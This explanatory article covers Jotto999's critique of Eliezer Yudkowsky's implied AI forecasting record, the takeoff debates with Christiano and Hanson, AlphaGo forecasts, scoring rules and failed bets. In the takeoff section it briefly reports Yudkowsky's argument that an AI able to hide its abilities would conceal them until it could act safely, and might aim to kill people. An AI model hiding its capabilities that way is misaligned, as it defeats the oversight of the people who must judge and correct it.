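# The Yudkowsky statements on forecasting success that Jotto999 criticized

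## The dispute and the standard for a forecasting record

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) since the early 2000s, has suggested several times that he foresaw the course of AI better than other people did. On May 20, 2022, Jotto999, a user of the discussion site LessWrong, objected in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*. Jotto999 argued that people earn credit as forecasters by publishing forecasts that others can score, that Yudkowsky had no such record, and that he nonetheless belittled people who had one. The complaint concerned the evidence for Yudkowsky's forecasting skill, so a reader could agree with him that AI is dangerous and coming soon and still think the complaint fair.

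Yudkowsky works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and expects that the first AI far beyond human ability will, by default, kill everyone. He also founded LessWrong and wrote a long series of essays there on how to reason well, which makes a complaint about his own reasoning more pointed. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, also takes the danger seriously but expects AI's effects to build up visibly over years. Ajeya Cotra wrote a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy on when AI will transform the world. According to *Biological Anchors*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Cotra put the chance of this happening at 10 percent by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100. Jotto999 makes forecasts on Metaculus, a website where users submit probabilities for future events. Sempere (2022) listed Jotto999's post first among the month's highlights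 in *Forecasting Newsletter*.

Some of the remarks that Jotto999 criticized arose in connection with chat-room debates that Yudkowsky held with Christiano, Cotra and others from September 2021. MIRI (2021) began publishing the logs that November and deliberately left them almost unedited, so they contain a good deal of irritation and thinking aloud.

### The disagreement about takeoff

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, defines "takeoff" as roughly AI's transition from having little influence on the world to having overwhelming influence. Yudkowsky first argued at length about its speed in 2008, with the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson expected a gradual takeoff like the Industrial Revolution, with many people improving many technologies over decades. Yudkowsky expected what he calls FOOM, in which an AI improves itself, the improved version is better at improving itself,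 and one project quickly gets far ahead of the rest of the world.

Christiano later took over arguing for gradualism, the view that AI's effects will grow along fairly continuous trends. But he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Astral Codex Ten's summary of the debate.

In a 2018 essay, Christiano made his view testable by predicting that world output will double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Output now doubles about every 25 years, growing a little under 3 percent a year. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year would require 100 percent. So Christiano expects several years of unprecedented growth, visible to everyone, before anything more extreme happens.

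Yudkowsky expects no such stage. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), the log of their first long exchange, he gave his main expectation as "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead". (The 5 percent was his recollection of the current rate, and he said later in the same exchange that he would want to check it.)

Christiano bases his case on how inventions generally develop. Before people build an impressive machine, they can usually build a somewhat worse one that is usually still worth having. So before anyone has an AI that could remake the economy in a year, somebody should have one that could remake it in four. Similarly, an AI that doubles the speed of AI research should come before one that makes it a thousand times as fast, and by then investors will have put in so much money that no small project can get far ahead of the others.

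Yudkowsky accepts that weaker machines will come before stronger ones but denies that their effects must be nearly as large. Chimpanzees share most of the human brain's design, he argued, yet have had far less than a tenth of the human effect on the planet. A nuclear pile in which each neutron produces 0.999 successors dies down, while an almost identical pile at 1.001 runs away. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or toolmaking, so a small change could uncover a large unused ability. AI companies constantly select for usefulness, so they should leave fewer such abilities undiscovered. This reply is reasonable, but it shows only that the human case may be a poor guide to AI, not that AI has no thresholds of its own.

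Two further arguments of Yudkowsky's matter more for forecasting, because they explain why economic statistics could look normal in the years before an AI catastrophe. He thinks that regulation and institutional inertia keep useful technology off the market. For example, researchers can design a vaccine in a day and then wait years for permission to sell it. The need for permission would not stop an AI intent on killing people. He also thinks that an AI able to hide its abilities would do so until it could act safely.

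Yudkowsky and Christiano can therefore disagree about nearly everything that matters and still make the same numerical forecasts for next year. Both are inclined to extend a trend line where one exists. Christiano expects fast growth to begin only when AI does a large share of the world's work, and expects output to stay near its trend until then. Yudkowsky expects output to stay near its trend right up to the end.

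The early years can settle little, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Sempere (2022) gave the usual rule in the March issue of *Forecasting Newsletter*, which is to derive predictions from each hypothesis and put less trust in the hypotheses whose predictions are worse. Suppose a gradualist gives a 95 percent probability to ordinary growth next year, and a believer in sudden takeoff gives 97 percent. If growth is ordinary, the odds shift toward the second view by a factor of 97/95, or about 1.02. After five such years, an observer who began at even odds would favor the second view by only about 53 to 47. Practically all the evidence would arrive at the end, and if Yudkowsky is right, nobody would survive to collect it.

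During the chat, Christiano thought that other questions might still separate the two views, and he and Yudkowsky looked for some to bet on, with little success. But if the views really agreed about everything observable beforehand, he told Yudkowsky, "I just don't think you should claim credit for the worldview making great predictions". He said that in that case nobody should mark the gradualist view down for bad predictions either. Jotto999 made largely the same complaint eight months later.

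### How a scored forecast works

Each Metaculus question has written conditions for deciding the answer. Users submit a probability, or a spread of probability over possible dates if the question is about timing, and can revise it as news comes in. The site combines their entries into a community forecast. When the conditions are met or the deadline passes, the question "resolves", and each user receives a score that depends on how much probability they had placed on what happened.

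One common scoring rule takes the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so a perfect score is zero. A forecaster who says 80 percent scores about −0.22 if the event happens and −1.61 if it does not. Exaggeration lowers the expected score. Someone who believes 80 percent can expect −0.50 by saying so and −0.64 by saying 95 percent.

Scores of this kind reward calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a forecaster gives 80 percent to each of fifty events and about forty happen, the forecaster is well calibrated. If only thirty happen, the forecaster was overconfident, and if forty-eight happen, underconfident. A single event could not show this, because an event with an 80 percent chance fails to happen one time in five.

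Jotto999 took this outlook from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studied both how badly experts often forecast and the "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate scored forecasts. The post relies heavily on two of Tetlock's findings: people get better at putting numbers on their beliefs with practice, and expertise in a subject gives a fairly small advantage in forecasting it. If both hold for AI, Yudkowsky's long study of the subject cannot substitute for a forecasting record.

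### The four requirements

Jotto999 asked four things of anyone who wants a forecaster's prestige:

1. The forecasts must be on record before the event.
2. They must be clear enough that people who disagree will still agree on whether the event happened.
3. They must carry probabilities, so that others can check calibration.
4. There must be enough of them to rule out luck and selective memory.

The second is harder than it looks. Metaculus has a question about the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Its writers tried to define it carefully, but it had ambiguities that might have stopped it from ever resolving, until a user named Matthew Barnett proposed fixes. Jotto999 had nonetheless heard people insist that AGI's arrival would be too dramatic for anyone to dispute. As for the fourth, a person who predicts five even-odds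 events by tossing a coin has a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right. Among three hundred commentators doing the same, about nine will have a perfect record.

Jotto999 illustrated what goes wrong without these rules by imagining a financial pundit who keeps warning that a recession may be coming, adds that nobody can know when, and reminds the audience of the warning after every fall in the market. The pundit can never be shown wrong, because recessions do come eventually, the warning had no date, and the quiet years in between are not counted against it. The comparison fits an undated warning very well, but it fits less well when someone says that a particular published forecast is too late, because that statement at least has a direction, and the published number could move the other way.

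Jotto999 saw some value in evidence weaker than a Metaculus record, such as bets. The post praised Yudkowsky for making a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan, and a later edit acknowledged another with Christiano.

Jotto999 also responded to the defense that questions resolving in three years cannot test a person's judgment about thirty. Jotto999 conceded that perhaps everyone is guessing at thirty years, but argued that people who have shown good calibration at three years should still have the better chance. This seems right as a way to judge people. A long run of good scores would have shown that Yudkowsky's confidence deserved respect in general, but not whose account of takeoff was correct, so long as both accounts implied the same answers to the short-term questions.

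Other people use the phrase "track record" more loosely. One commenter pointed out that most would count the chemist Linus Pauling's discoveries as part of his record, along with his bad arguments for huge doses of vitamin C, although he attached no probabilities to either. That matches ordinary speech, but it lets each reader choose which successes and failures to count, which Jotto999's rules are meant to prevent.

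### The criticized statements

The post drew on four pieces of writing. One of them, the essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), attacks the method behind Cotra's report.

| Date | Where it appeared | Substance |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Public comment in reply to Christiano | Events since 2008 had favored Yudkowsky over Hanson |
| Late 2021 | *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* | He declined to name years for AGI or put probabilities on them |
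| April 18, 2022 | Tweet | Forecasters were slowly moving to where he had been years earlier |
| May 12, 2022 | Tweet | Forecasters had needed an obvious jolt to reach a conclusion open to them before |

Yudkowsky made both remarks about Metaculus in tweets, the first about five months after the 2021 conversations ended. They concerned the site's question on "weak" AGI, which asks when a single AI system will pass a fixed set of tests. The November comment is also outside the chat logs, though it is part of the same argument with Christiano. The setting has some bearing on how to judge the remarks. Christiano was a named opponent who could reply and propose a bet, and he did both. The tweets were aimed at a crowd of mostly unpaid volunteers who had made their numerical forecasts public, which Yudkowsky had not done.

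The first version of the post said that Yudkowsky had several times "claimed" to have a great forecasting track record. A commenter disputed this, calling it an unfair exaggeration based on the quotations in the post. The commenter had expected a boast about beating Metaculus and was ready to be annoyed, but found milder remarks. As a parallel, the commenter said that a person can believe their own AGI forecasts are better than the typical Metaculus forecast on that subject, while admitting to almost no track record and expecting to do worse than the site on most other questions.

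Jotto999 conceded that Yudkowsky had never said it outright, but maintained that several of his remarks heavily implied it, especially what he had written to Christiano. Jotto999 then edited the post, which now shows "claimed" struck out and followed by "implied".

The commenter was right about the wording, which weakens the charge somewhat, because Yudkowsky had not described a scored record. But the correction does not show that he had one. Someone can believe that the date in a published forecast is too late without a history of success on other questions, but anyone who wants credit for that belief has to say how much too late the date is and how confident they are. In the writings that Jotto999 quoted, Yudkowsky came closest to doing this when he admitted that his behavior seemed to reveal a median "well before 2050".

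## The 2021 claims that events had favored Yudkowsky's view

Yudkowsky spoke most directly about his past forecasts in the comment he addressed to Christiano in November 2021. He wrote that, going by what had happened since, he had come off better than Robin Hanson in their debate about FOOM. He also thought that his early judgment of how much AGI would matter had held up better than what early effective altruists were saying, leaving aside those who followed him. (Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. Many of its members now work on AI safety.)

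Yudkowsky said that two other people had made correct bold predictions about AI. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the company DeepMind, had predicted that deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks, would work at all, and then that he could conquer the board game Go. Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, had predicted that just making such networks bigger would produce GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI's text generators of 2019 and 2020, when many expected progress to peter out. Yudkowsky said Christiano could start "producing a track record like this" without betting, by publishing whatever he found both bold and predictable about the next five years.

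Christiano answered that "most things just aren't bold and predictable" and that his disagreements were modest. He has a point, since someone who says 70 percent where others say 50 can be the better forecaster for years without making a memorable prediction.

Hassabis and Amodei are better examples than most, because both spent years acting on their predictions before the results came in. But Yudkowsky chose them after they had succeeded. A list chosen this way leaves out researchers who were just as sure of approaches that failed, so it cannot show how often bold predictions come true. Yudkowsky also had not shared the prediction about Go. He has said that he would not have predicted AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and that he lost money betting against the speed of its progress.

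The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo defended the claim about effective altruists in a comment under *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*. He recalled that a decade earlier, some people thought AGI would never arrive or never matter, and the middle opinion was that it might matter but was 50 to 100 years off. Yudkowsky was at the other extreme, saying that it was very important and coming sooner than people thought. If this one person's memory is roughly right, Yudkowsky deserves the credit he asked for. As of 2026, AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which makes it hard to call the subject unimportant.

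### The 2008 debate with Hanson

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on the blog Overcoming Bias from 2008, debated in person in 2011, and wrote follow-ups until 2013. The collected text is about 700 pages long. Yudkowsky's main scenario for FOOM was "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he had borrowed. In this scenario, a small team with some deep new insights triggers FOOM, which takes weeks or hours.

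| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson |
|---|---|---|
| Do hand-entered facts help a machine to think? | Hardly at all | Yes, they are a promising start |
| Which comes first, AI built from scratch or a copied human brain? | AI built from scratch | A copied brain, by a small margin |
| What does progress depend on? | A few deep insights | Many small improvements, stored knowledge and hardware |
| Will rival projects share what they learn? | Rarely, because their designs differ | Yes, because designs converge |

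Christiano tried to score the debate in 2022, in a comment under Jotto999's post. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a longer 2023 LessWrong review by another writer, searched the debate's text for predictions that events had since tested and asked which man's followers would have been more surprised.

Yudkowsky's clearest win concerns CYC, a project that stores facts about the world as hand-written logical statements. Hanson admired CYC and, as the LessWrong user Zack Davis pointed out, had predicted that AIs able to use it would be feasible well before AIs able to use ordinary human writing. Yudkowsky thought that CYC contained almost no real knowledge, and he proposed testing this by replacing all its English words with meaningless symbols and seeing what it could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play exactly as before after such a change, while CYC would be left with a little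 simple mathematics. Large language models, which learn from huge quantities of ordinary text, have settled the disagreement in Yudkowsky's favor. No leading system in 2026 depends on CYC. By 2011, Hanson had already allowed that CYC might have the wrong content or format.

Being right about CYC does not show that Yudkowsky foresaw language models. In a later conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he recalled having told Hanson that humans have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", which suggested that one mental design could serve many purposes. He said GPT-3 had turned out to be even simpler and more general than he had argued. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reports searching the debate for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" without finding this argument. The closest match was a claim that an AI able to do biology research as humans do could also learn many other jobs, which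 addresses the AI's breadth but not whether its design would be simple. Yudkowsky has also conceded that AI improved a great deal through scaling alone, without the self-improvement he had told Hanson would be necessary.

Yudkowsky also looks better on emulations, which are detailed scans of human brains run as software. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and AI built from scratch is far ahead. But this should change an observer's view only a little, because Hanson had favored emulations by a small margin. Suppose Hanson gave emulations a 55 percent chance of coming first and Yudkowsky gave them 20 percent (both figures are invented). If AI built from scratch comes first, the odds shift toward Yudkowsky by a factor of 80/45, which is less than two.

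Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed less about timelines in the debate than people tend to remember. Both thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive this century, and Yudkowsky said that neither of them knew the decade. The large gap comes from a separate estimate of roughly 300 years, which Hanson reached by asking researchers how far their fields had come toward human ability. Melanie Mitchell, who studies reasoning by analogy, had reported 5 percent progress in 20 years, and Murray Shanahan had reported 10 percent for knowledge representation. At a steady pace, those answers imply 400 and 200 years in all. In 2022 Christiano gave an OpenAI model ten letter puzzles of the kind Mitchell used, and it got nine right. He called Hanson's method crazy, and the method looks worse given what AI can do in 2026.

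Hanson was closer to right about who builds AI and with what resources. Yudkowsky had estimated that a mind about as clever as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even from 1996. Hanson thought that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, the computing power that researchers used for training runs doubled every six months from 2012 to 2020, which is 16 doublings, or growth of about 65,000 times.

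Yudkowsky replies that AI projects use so much computing power because the researchers are not clever enough to manage with less. This could be true, and spending by AI companies cannot refute a claim about what is possible on a desktop. But the basement scenario was a forecast of what people would do, and they have instead used a lot of computing power. Commenters on the review raised a better objection, that improved algorithms also explain much of the progress. This reduces Hanson's advantage, but his forecast was still closer, because Yudkowsky had expected to need very little hardware.

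The size of the teams was harder to judge in 2022. Christiano wrote that AI projects had become billion-dollar efforts, so nine people taking over the world looked even less plausible than it had in 2008. LessWrong user habryka replied that OpenAI had only about 30 people when it released GPT-2 and perhaps 60 for GPT-3. Christiano thought that fewer than ten had worked on GPT-2, and probably on GPT-3 too, but neither model was anywhere near taking over the world. Ten months later Davis counted 290 names on GPT-4's contributor list, and habryka accepted this as evidence against his view. In 2026 the leading companies raise tens of billions of dollars, and a basement team is not a serious competitor. But habryka also argued that an AI could destroy civilization without its owner first becoming as large as the world economy. That point still holds, so Hanson can be right about the industry and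 still be wrong about the danger.

It is still unclear whether one project will race ahead of the rest, but the evidence so far favors Hanson. Yudkowsky argued that AIs with different designs could hardly exchange what they had learned, and that this would be difficult even for AIs with the same design, so an improvement to one project would stay there. But most of the field converged on neural networks, and largely on one design, the transformer, so a better transformer helps with speech, images and text. The review sided with Hanson on both points. Some commenters thought Yudkowsky was right about exchanging knowledge, because companies mostly train each new language model from scratch, and merging two models generally works only if they share their early training. Others replied that hobbyists were already improving small models by training them on GPT-4's output.

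Several companies now have models of similar strength, and the best freely downloadable ones are only months behind. However, Yudkowsky predicted a runaway lead for when AI does most of the work of improving AI. AI systems now do a growing share of the leading companies' research, so the test that matters most to him may only be starting now.

Christiano saw no "unambiguous upper hand" overall. He thought Yudkowsky had clearly won on general optimism about AI, where Hanson looked unusually bad, and he also preferred Yudkowsky's expectation that general methods would beat separate engineering for each field. But he found other, equally important claims that had gone badly for Yudkowsky. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* put Hanson slightly ahead, but allowed that a reader who gave CYC enough weight could call it a draw.

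Much of the difference comes from how readers count errors. Yudkowsky's expectations of small teams, little hardware and a handful of insights all follow from one belief, that progress would come mostly from having the right idea. A reader who counts these as three errors can conclude that Hanson won comfortably, while one who counts them as a single error can conclude that Yudkowsky won. The text gives no rule for choosing between these counts. Davis thought that Hanson had plainly been wrong about CYC, but still warned that explaining afterward why events did not surprise your side is hardly harder than arguing for your side in the first place. Hindsight can show that a specific idea was wrong, as it has with CYC, but it cannot measure either man's calibration, because neither attached probabilities to most of what he said.

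Christiano would not have learned much from a Yudkowsky win over Hanson. Hanson's worst mistakes concerned hand-built knowledge, brain emulations and a 300-year wait, and Christiano's gradualism does not rely on any of these.

### AlphaGo and the corrected odds

Yudkowsky's argument against gradualists in general was that AlphaGo had surprised them. The program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in March 2016. In the September 2021 chats, Yudkowsky recalled that superforecasters had given it a 20 percent chance of winning and that he had not disagreed. He concluded that the superforecasters had already failed once, while he had since changed his mind.

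A reader of the published log looked up the old forecasts. On March 8, 2016, the day before the first game, the forecast probability of an AlphaGo win was 65 percent on the public site Good Judgment Open, where it had been fairly stable for a month, and 64 percent on Metaculus. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecast of 65 percent scores −0.43 if AlphaGo wins, and a forecast of 20 percent scores −1.61.

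The reader acknowledged that Yudkowsky might have meant another source. Both sites also accept forecasts from anyone, so their figures don't come only from superforecasters. Still, the dated public forecasts on both sites leaned toward the correct outcome, and Yudkowsky, by his own account, did not. On these figures, AlphaGo is weak evidence in favor of forecasting crowds, although Yudkowsky had cited it as a reason to distrust them.

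AlphaGo had surprised people earlier, with the news that it had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui. The match took place in October 2015, and DeepMind kept the result quiet until January 2016. The crowds that gave 65 percent already knew about it. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom noted that Go programs were gaining about one amateur rank a year and might beat the world champion in about a decade, but they needed about two years. A Metaculus question from the time also suggests that the news was a surprise, although the question covered only 2016, and a person can expect a breakthrough soon without expecting it that year.

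On January 27, 2016, Yudkowsky wrote on Facebook that DeepMind's result was a sign that little time remained, unlike Deep Blue's victory at chess or the arrival of robotic cars. He gave no probability or date, but he wrote this six weeks before the match with Lee, so it is better evidence of his judgment than anything he remembered in 2021.

During the chat, Christiano tried to measure how far the program departed from the trend. Go players measure differences in strength in "stones", named for the extra stones a weaker player receives as a head start. Go programs had gained about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015. The version that beat Fan Hui was four or five stones stronger than the best program of 2012, which is close to the trend over four years. Faster hardware explained about one of those stones.

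AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor that learned without studying any human games, broke the trend. DeepMind's ratings put it about 3,200 points above the 2012 program on the Elo scale, which converts differences in strength into chances of winning. At the earlier pace of 200 points a year, that gain would have taken 16 years instead of about five, so it came 11 years early. Christiano subtracted at least two years for extra hardware and a little more because programs that play against themselves tend to get inflated ratings, which left seven to nine years. In a note he added to the log, he settled on about ten and agreed that this was much more than the five he had first suggested.

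Yudkowsky was right that something large had happened with AlphaGo. Christiano did not think it counted against gradualism, because hardly anyone had invested in Go programs before DeepMind, and he expects smooth progress mainly where many people already spend heavily. This explanation fits the rest of his view, but he published his main essay on takeoff in 2018, after AlphaGo's results were known, so they could not have refuted any prediction in it.

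Yudkowsky objected that somebody can always find a smooth curve in hindsight, and that there will be one when the world ends too. On Go, Christiano could answer that the graph he used dated from 2014. The objection is reasonable, but forecasters can address it by naming the curves beforehand, and Christiano was offering to bet on nearly anything.

Yudkowsky also cited AlphaGo Zero as evidence against Hanson, who had argued that an AI would need the knowledge that humans have accumulated over centuries. The program discarded all human knowledge of Go and played better as a result. Hanson replied that he had always expected narrow tools to make quick progress without such knowledge. Language models are evidence for Hanson's view that AI needs human knowledge, since they are first trained on a large share of everything people have written. A commenter on the 2023 review went further and said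 that these systems mostly did not produce new knowledge. That is no longer true, because AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics. AI therefore seems to need human knowledge to start with but is not limited to it, which neither man clearly predicted.

### What counts as a track record

Jotto999 did not accept any of this as a forecasting record. In reply to Yudkowsky's November comment, Jotto999 wrote that the claims left too much room for interpretation and ended with "Log score or it didn't happen."

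In June 2022, a month after Jotto999's post, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel published *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. Garfinkel argued that people should not give Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk more weight than those of other intelligent people who had studied the subject for a long time. As evidence, he listed several of Yudkowsky's dramatic predictions. In 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would likely cause human extinction. In 2001 he apparently thought that his own small team could build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". Garfinkel also cited the basement scenario from the debate with Hanson, which he thought very likely to prove wrong, although he conceded in a footnote that Hanson had been wrong about CYC.

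Garfinkel said that he had cherry-picked the examples and that a full survey would make Yudkowsky look better. He defended the selection by saying that Yudkowsky's admirers already knew about the successes and that Yudkowsky often drew attention to them himself. In a later comment, he admitted that he should have explained how he found the examples and that the post had not done enough to support its conclusion about deference. The list shows that Yudkowsky has more than once been very confident and wrong about when a technology would arrive, but not how often, because nobody has counted the predictions it leaves out.

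Ngo objected to the whole approach. He argued that people who break new ground will have mixed records, and that most people with clean records have never made a large claim. He thought effective altruists' large shift toward Yudkowsky's views over the past decade was much stronger evidence. Garfinkel answered that a person can be an unusually original thinker without giving unusually reliable probabilities. That distinction seems correct, and Ngo himself thought Yudkowsky overconfident. The shift is also weaker evidence than it looks, because some effective altruists changed their minds out of respect for Yudkowsky, and their agreement adds no evidence beyond his own opinion.

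When Jotto999 shared Garfinkel's post on Twitter, Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, objected that Jotto999 had insisted only scored forecasts could count when Yudkowsky praised his own record, but had then promoted a case against him based entirely on unscored ones. Bensinger did not mind a strict definition of "track record" so long as Jotto999 applied it to criticism as well as praise. He also thought Jotto999 held a radical view of forecasting that almost nobody in the field lived up to, and was using it against one person.

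Jotto999 replied that Garfinkel's post was not a forecasting record either. But when someone without a scored record suggests he has anticipated events well, others may reasonably point to things he said that look wrong, even if nobody can score them. Otherwise no one could question a pundit who avoids giving numbers.

This answer works for a limited purpose, because a few bad misses are enough to rebut the suggestion that someone has a reliably good record, even if they aren't typical. Showing that Yudkowsky is a bad forecaster would take the same complete, scored list that Jotto999 demands from him.

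Bensinger called the reply much more defensible than what Jotto999 had seemed to be saying before. He still thought that a hundred scored forecasts about AI benchmarks from each prominent person would supply only 1 to 10 percent of the evidence about who reasons well about AGI. He said he would change his mind considerably if someone could predict the progress of machine learning really well for years. He did not expect Yudkowsky or himself to do this, because he was fairly sure neither of them knew how.

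## The search for bets in 2021 and the one bet that was made

Christiano answered the AlphaGo argument by asking Yudkowsky to bet. On September 21, 2021, he told Yudkowsky to pick any quantity or yes-or-no question, and promised a forecast that Yudkowsky could bet against. He suggested the economic value of language models two, five and ten years later, scores on benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems), progress in robotics, and the wages and sizes of various industries. Cotra suggested betting on whether coding models would double programmers' productivity and whether good hardware and software researchers would earn $20 million a year. The three discussed bets for more than an hour and agreed on none.

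### Why the proposals failed

Cotra's most specific proposal was a bet on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems. She thought Yudkowsky should bet that scores would beat Christiano's forecast, since he expects trends to break upward more often than Christiano does. Yudkowsky replied that he wouldn't necessarily predict a break for a benchmark that already had two years of data. He first wanted to know that Christiano's forecast differed from the one he would have made himself by extending the trend. Cotra asked whether he would prefer to bet on six benchmarks instead of one. She also offered him a bet against a fixed method that would project scores from the size of future models. He accepted neither offer.

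Yudkowsky probably passed up a good bet. In the summer of 2021, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt had commissioned professional forecasts of the best score on the MATH benchmark, and the forecasters expected about 13 percent by June 2022. Google's model Minerva reached 50 percent that month. Christiano never gave his own number for MATH, so it is unclear whether he would have lost, but he would have lost badly with any forecast close to the professionals'.

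Yudkowsky proposed betting on how long AI takes to go from barely managing a narrow task to beating the best humans at it. He predicted that this time would keep shrinking, as it had from chess to Go. Christiano was keen and asked which task to use. Chess and Go have ratings that put people and programs on one scale, but Codex, OpenAI's coding model, was harder to compare with people because it did only part of a programmer's job. Christiano suggested using pay as the scale and timing how long AI took to get from the work of a $50,000 engineer to that of a $500,000 one. Yudkowsky thought this would favor him. However, Christiano also expected the time to shrink, from decades in chess and Go to years, so they needed to find specific numbers they disagreed on. Yudkowsky feared that once somebody collected the data, they would both extrapolate the same downward trend.

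Yudkowsky also wanted a bet that worked like a financial option, which costs little and pays a lot if a price moves sharply. He wanted Christiano to sell him cheap insurance against a portfolio of trends breaking upward, because he could not have said in 2015 that Go in particular would jump. Cotra objected that nothing in Christiano's view required him to sell below the market price. Christiano said that any way of counting upward breaks would give them a bet, but nobody came up with a way to count them. Yudkowsky suspected that once the terms became concrete, Christiano would agree that something in the portfolio might well jump.

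Yudkowsky's general explanation was that both men "default strongly to superforecaster standard techniques" until close to the end, so each makes the same forecast as any competent forecaster. He added that he had decided not to put effort into learning to beat superforecasters in particular fields, even though it might gain him prestige. Christiano said that this seemed fair. The choice is reasonable for someone with other work to do, but it means going without the evidence that the effort would have produced.

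Christiano minded being told, by someone who had made that choice, that reality keeps surprising people who reason as he does. As he had said the week before, neither man could claim the better record if their forecasts agreed. He also doubted that they did. He found it odd that Yudkowsky would know one deep truth about AGI that would surprise people like Christiano, but no smaller truths of the same kind about anything else. Yudkowsky's answer to the first point was that he claimed to know little about the years before the end. This explains why he had no bets to offer, but it is also a reason not to expect him to have a good record on those years.

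The argument continued that November in LessWrong comments, where it turned to which of them was holding up a bet. Yudkowsky repeated that Christiano could publish his own five-year forecasts instead. He wrote that Christiano seemed to want him either to name a bet or to retract his statement that AlphaGo had surprised gradualists, and that he didn't see why one followed from the other. Christiano replied that if Yudkowsky had made him the same open offer, he would have picked a question and they would already have bets. But he conceded that he had been wrong to claim the high ground if the best course was to drop the matter. He said he had done so out of frustration with Yudkowsky's harsh commentary on his takeoff essay.

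Christiano made the more usable offers, naming about ten quantities and extending an open invitation. Yudkowsky also proposed two bets and accepted a third in the same comment thread.

### The informal forecasts

Toward the end of the September 21 session, Yudkowsky suggested a looser exercise. The two men would each say what they expected over the next few years, and somebody would review the log later. If one man gave the other's prediction a thumbs-up, it would not count for either side. They hid some of their numbers behind spoiler tags so that neither would influence the other.

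Yudkowsky said he would start to be surprised if AGI cost more than a factory of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Christiano guessed about $10 trillion for the whole effort, including chips and data centers. Yudkowsky then said that an observer should begin to weakly favor Christiano's picture once spending on particular AGI projects passed $50 billion, and that at $10 trillion the evidence might favor it by 20 to 1.

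Spending has probably passed the lower mark. The Next Web reported in November 2026, in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. That implies costs of about $21 billion in three months, or more than $80 billion a year. Some of this pays for serving customers. Yudkowsky also later spoke of $50 billion invested in a single model, which is a stricter test. On the looser wording, Christiano earns the weak point that Yudkowsky offered him.

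In the November comments, Yudkowsky and Christiano compared romantic chatbots with self-driving cars. Christiano said he would be "pretty surprised" if the chatbots passed $1 billion a year in revenue before the cars passed $10 billion. Yudkowsky guessed that the chatbots would reach $1 billion before cars could drive themselves freely on the roads. TechCrunch reported in August 2025, citing the research firm Appfigures, that AI companion apps were on course to take in about $120 million that year. Press reports around the end of 2025 put the annual revenue of Waymo, the leading robotaxi company, at roughly $350 million. To reach Christiano's thresholds in 2026, the apps would have had to grow eightfold and Waymo nearly thirtyfold.

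Neither side has clearly won, and the chatbot figure depends on which uses are counted. Many people use general chatbots for company. If romantic use accounted for 2.5 percent of OpenAI's revenue at its third-quarter rate, it would already be worth $1 billion a year, but nobody publishes that share. The question would have needed much more precise wording to serve as a bet.

Christiano did worse on coding. In the first long exchange, on September 14, he guessed that the value of Codex would start below $10 million a year and double annually. Four doublings from 2021 would put it below $160 million in 2025. In November 2025, Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, alone reached a rate of $1 billion a year. Yudkowsky had said that if he bet on any AI product's income jumping, he would choose coding or romantic chatbots, because regulators interfere with them less. His instinct about coding was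 good, but he had added that getting him to bet at all would be "a hard sell".

Christiano also expected Nvidia, whose chips train most AI models, to lose its high profit margins and to do worse than other companies exposed to AI. He was happy to use TSMC's shares as the comparison. By the end of 2025, Nvidia's shares had risen far more than TSMC's and its margins were higher than before. The miss counts against Christiano, but Yudkowsky gets no credit for it because he made no opposing forecast. Christiano had warned him that he could not claim vindication without one.

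One of these forecasts concerned the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. In a session soon after September 21, Yudkowsky suggested that a machine proof before any large growth in the world economy would fit his view better than Christiano's. Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance that an automated proof would come before sustained world growth of 7 percent a year. Yudkowsky put the chance of a proof before the end of the world at perhaps 40 percent if the end came within about five years, and 65 percent if it came later.

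In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. World growth has stayed far below 7 percent. Yudkowsky expected the end to come before any such growth, so his figures can stand in for a forecast on Christiano's question. If they do, the proof favors him by a factor of between 1.2 (0.40/0.33) and about 2 (0.65/0.33). A strict judge might deny that the proof was "automated", because Alpöge guided the approach. Christiano had also said that a proof coming first would not surprise him much.

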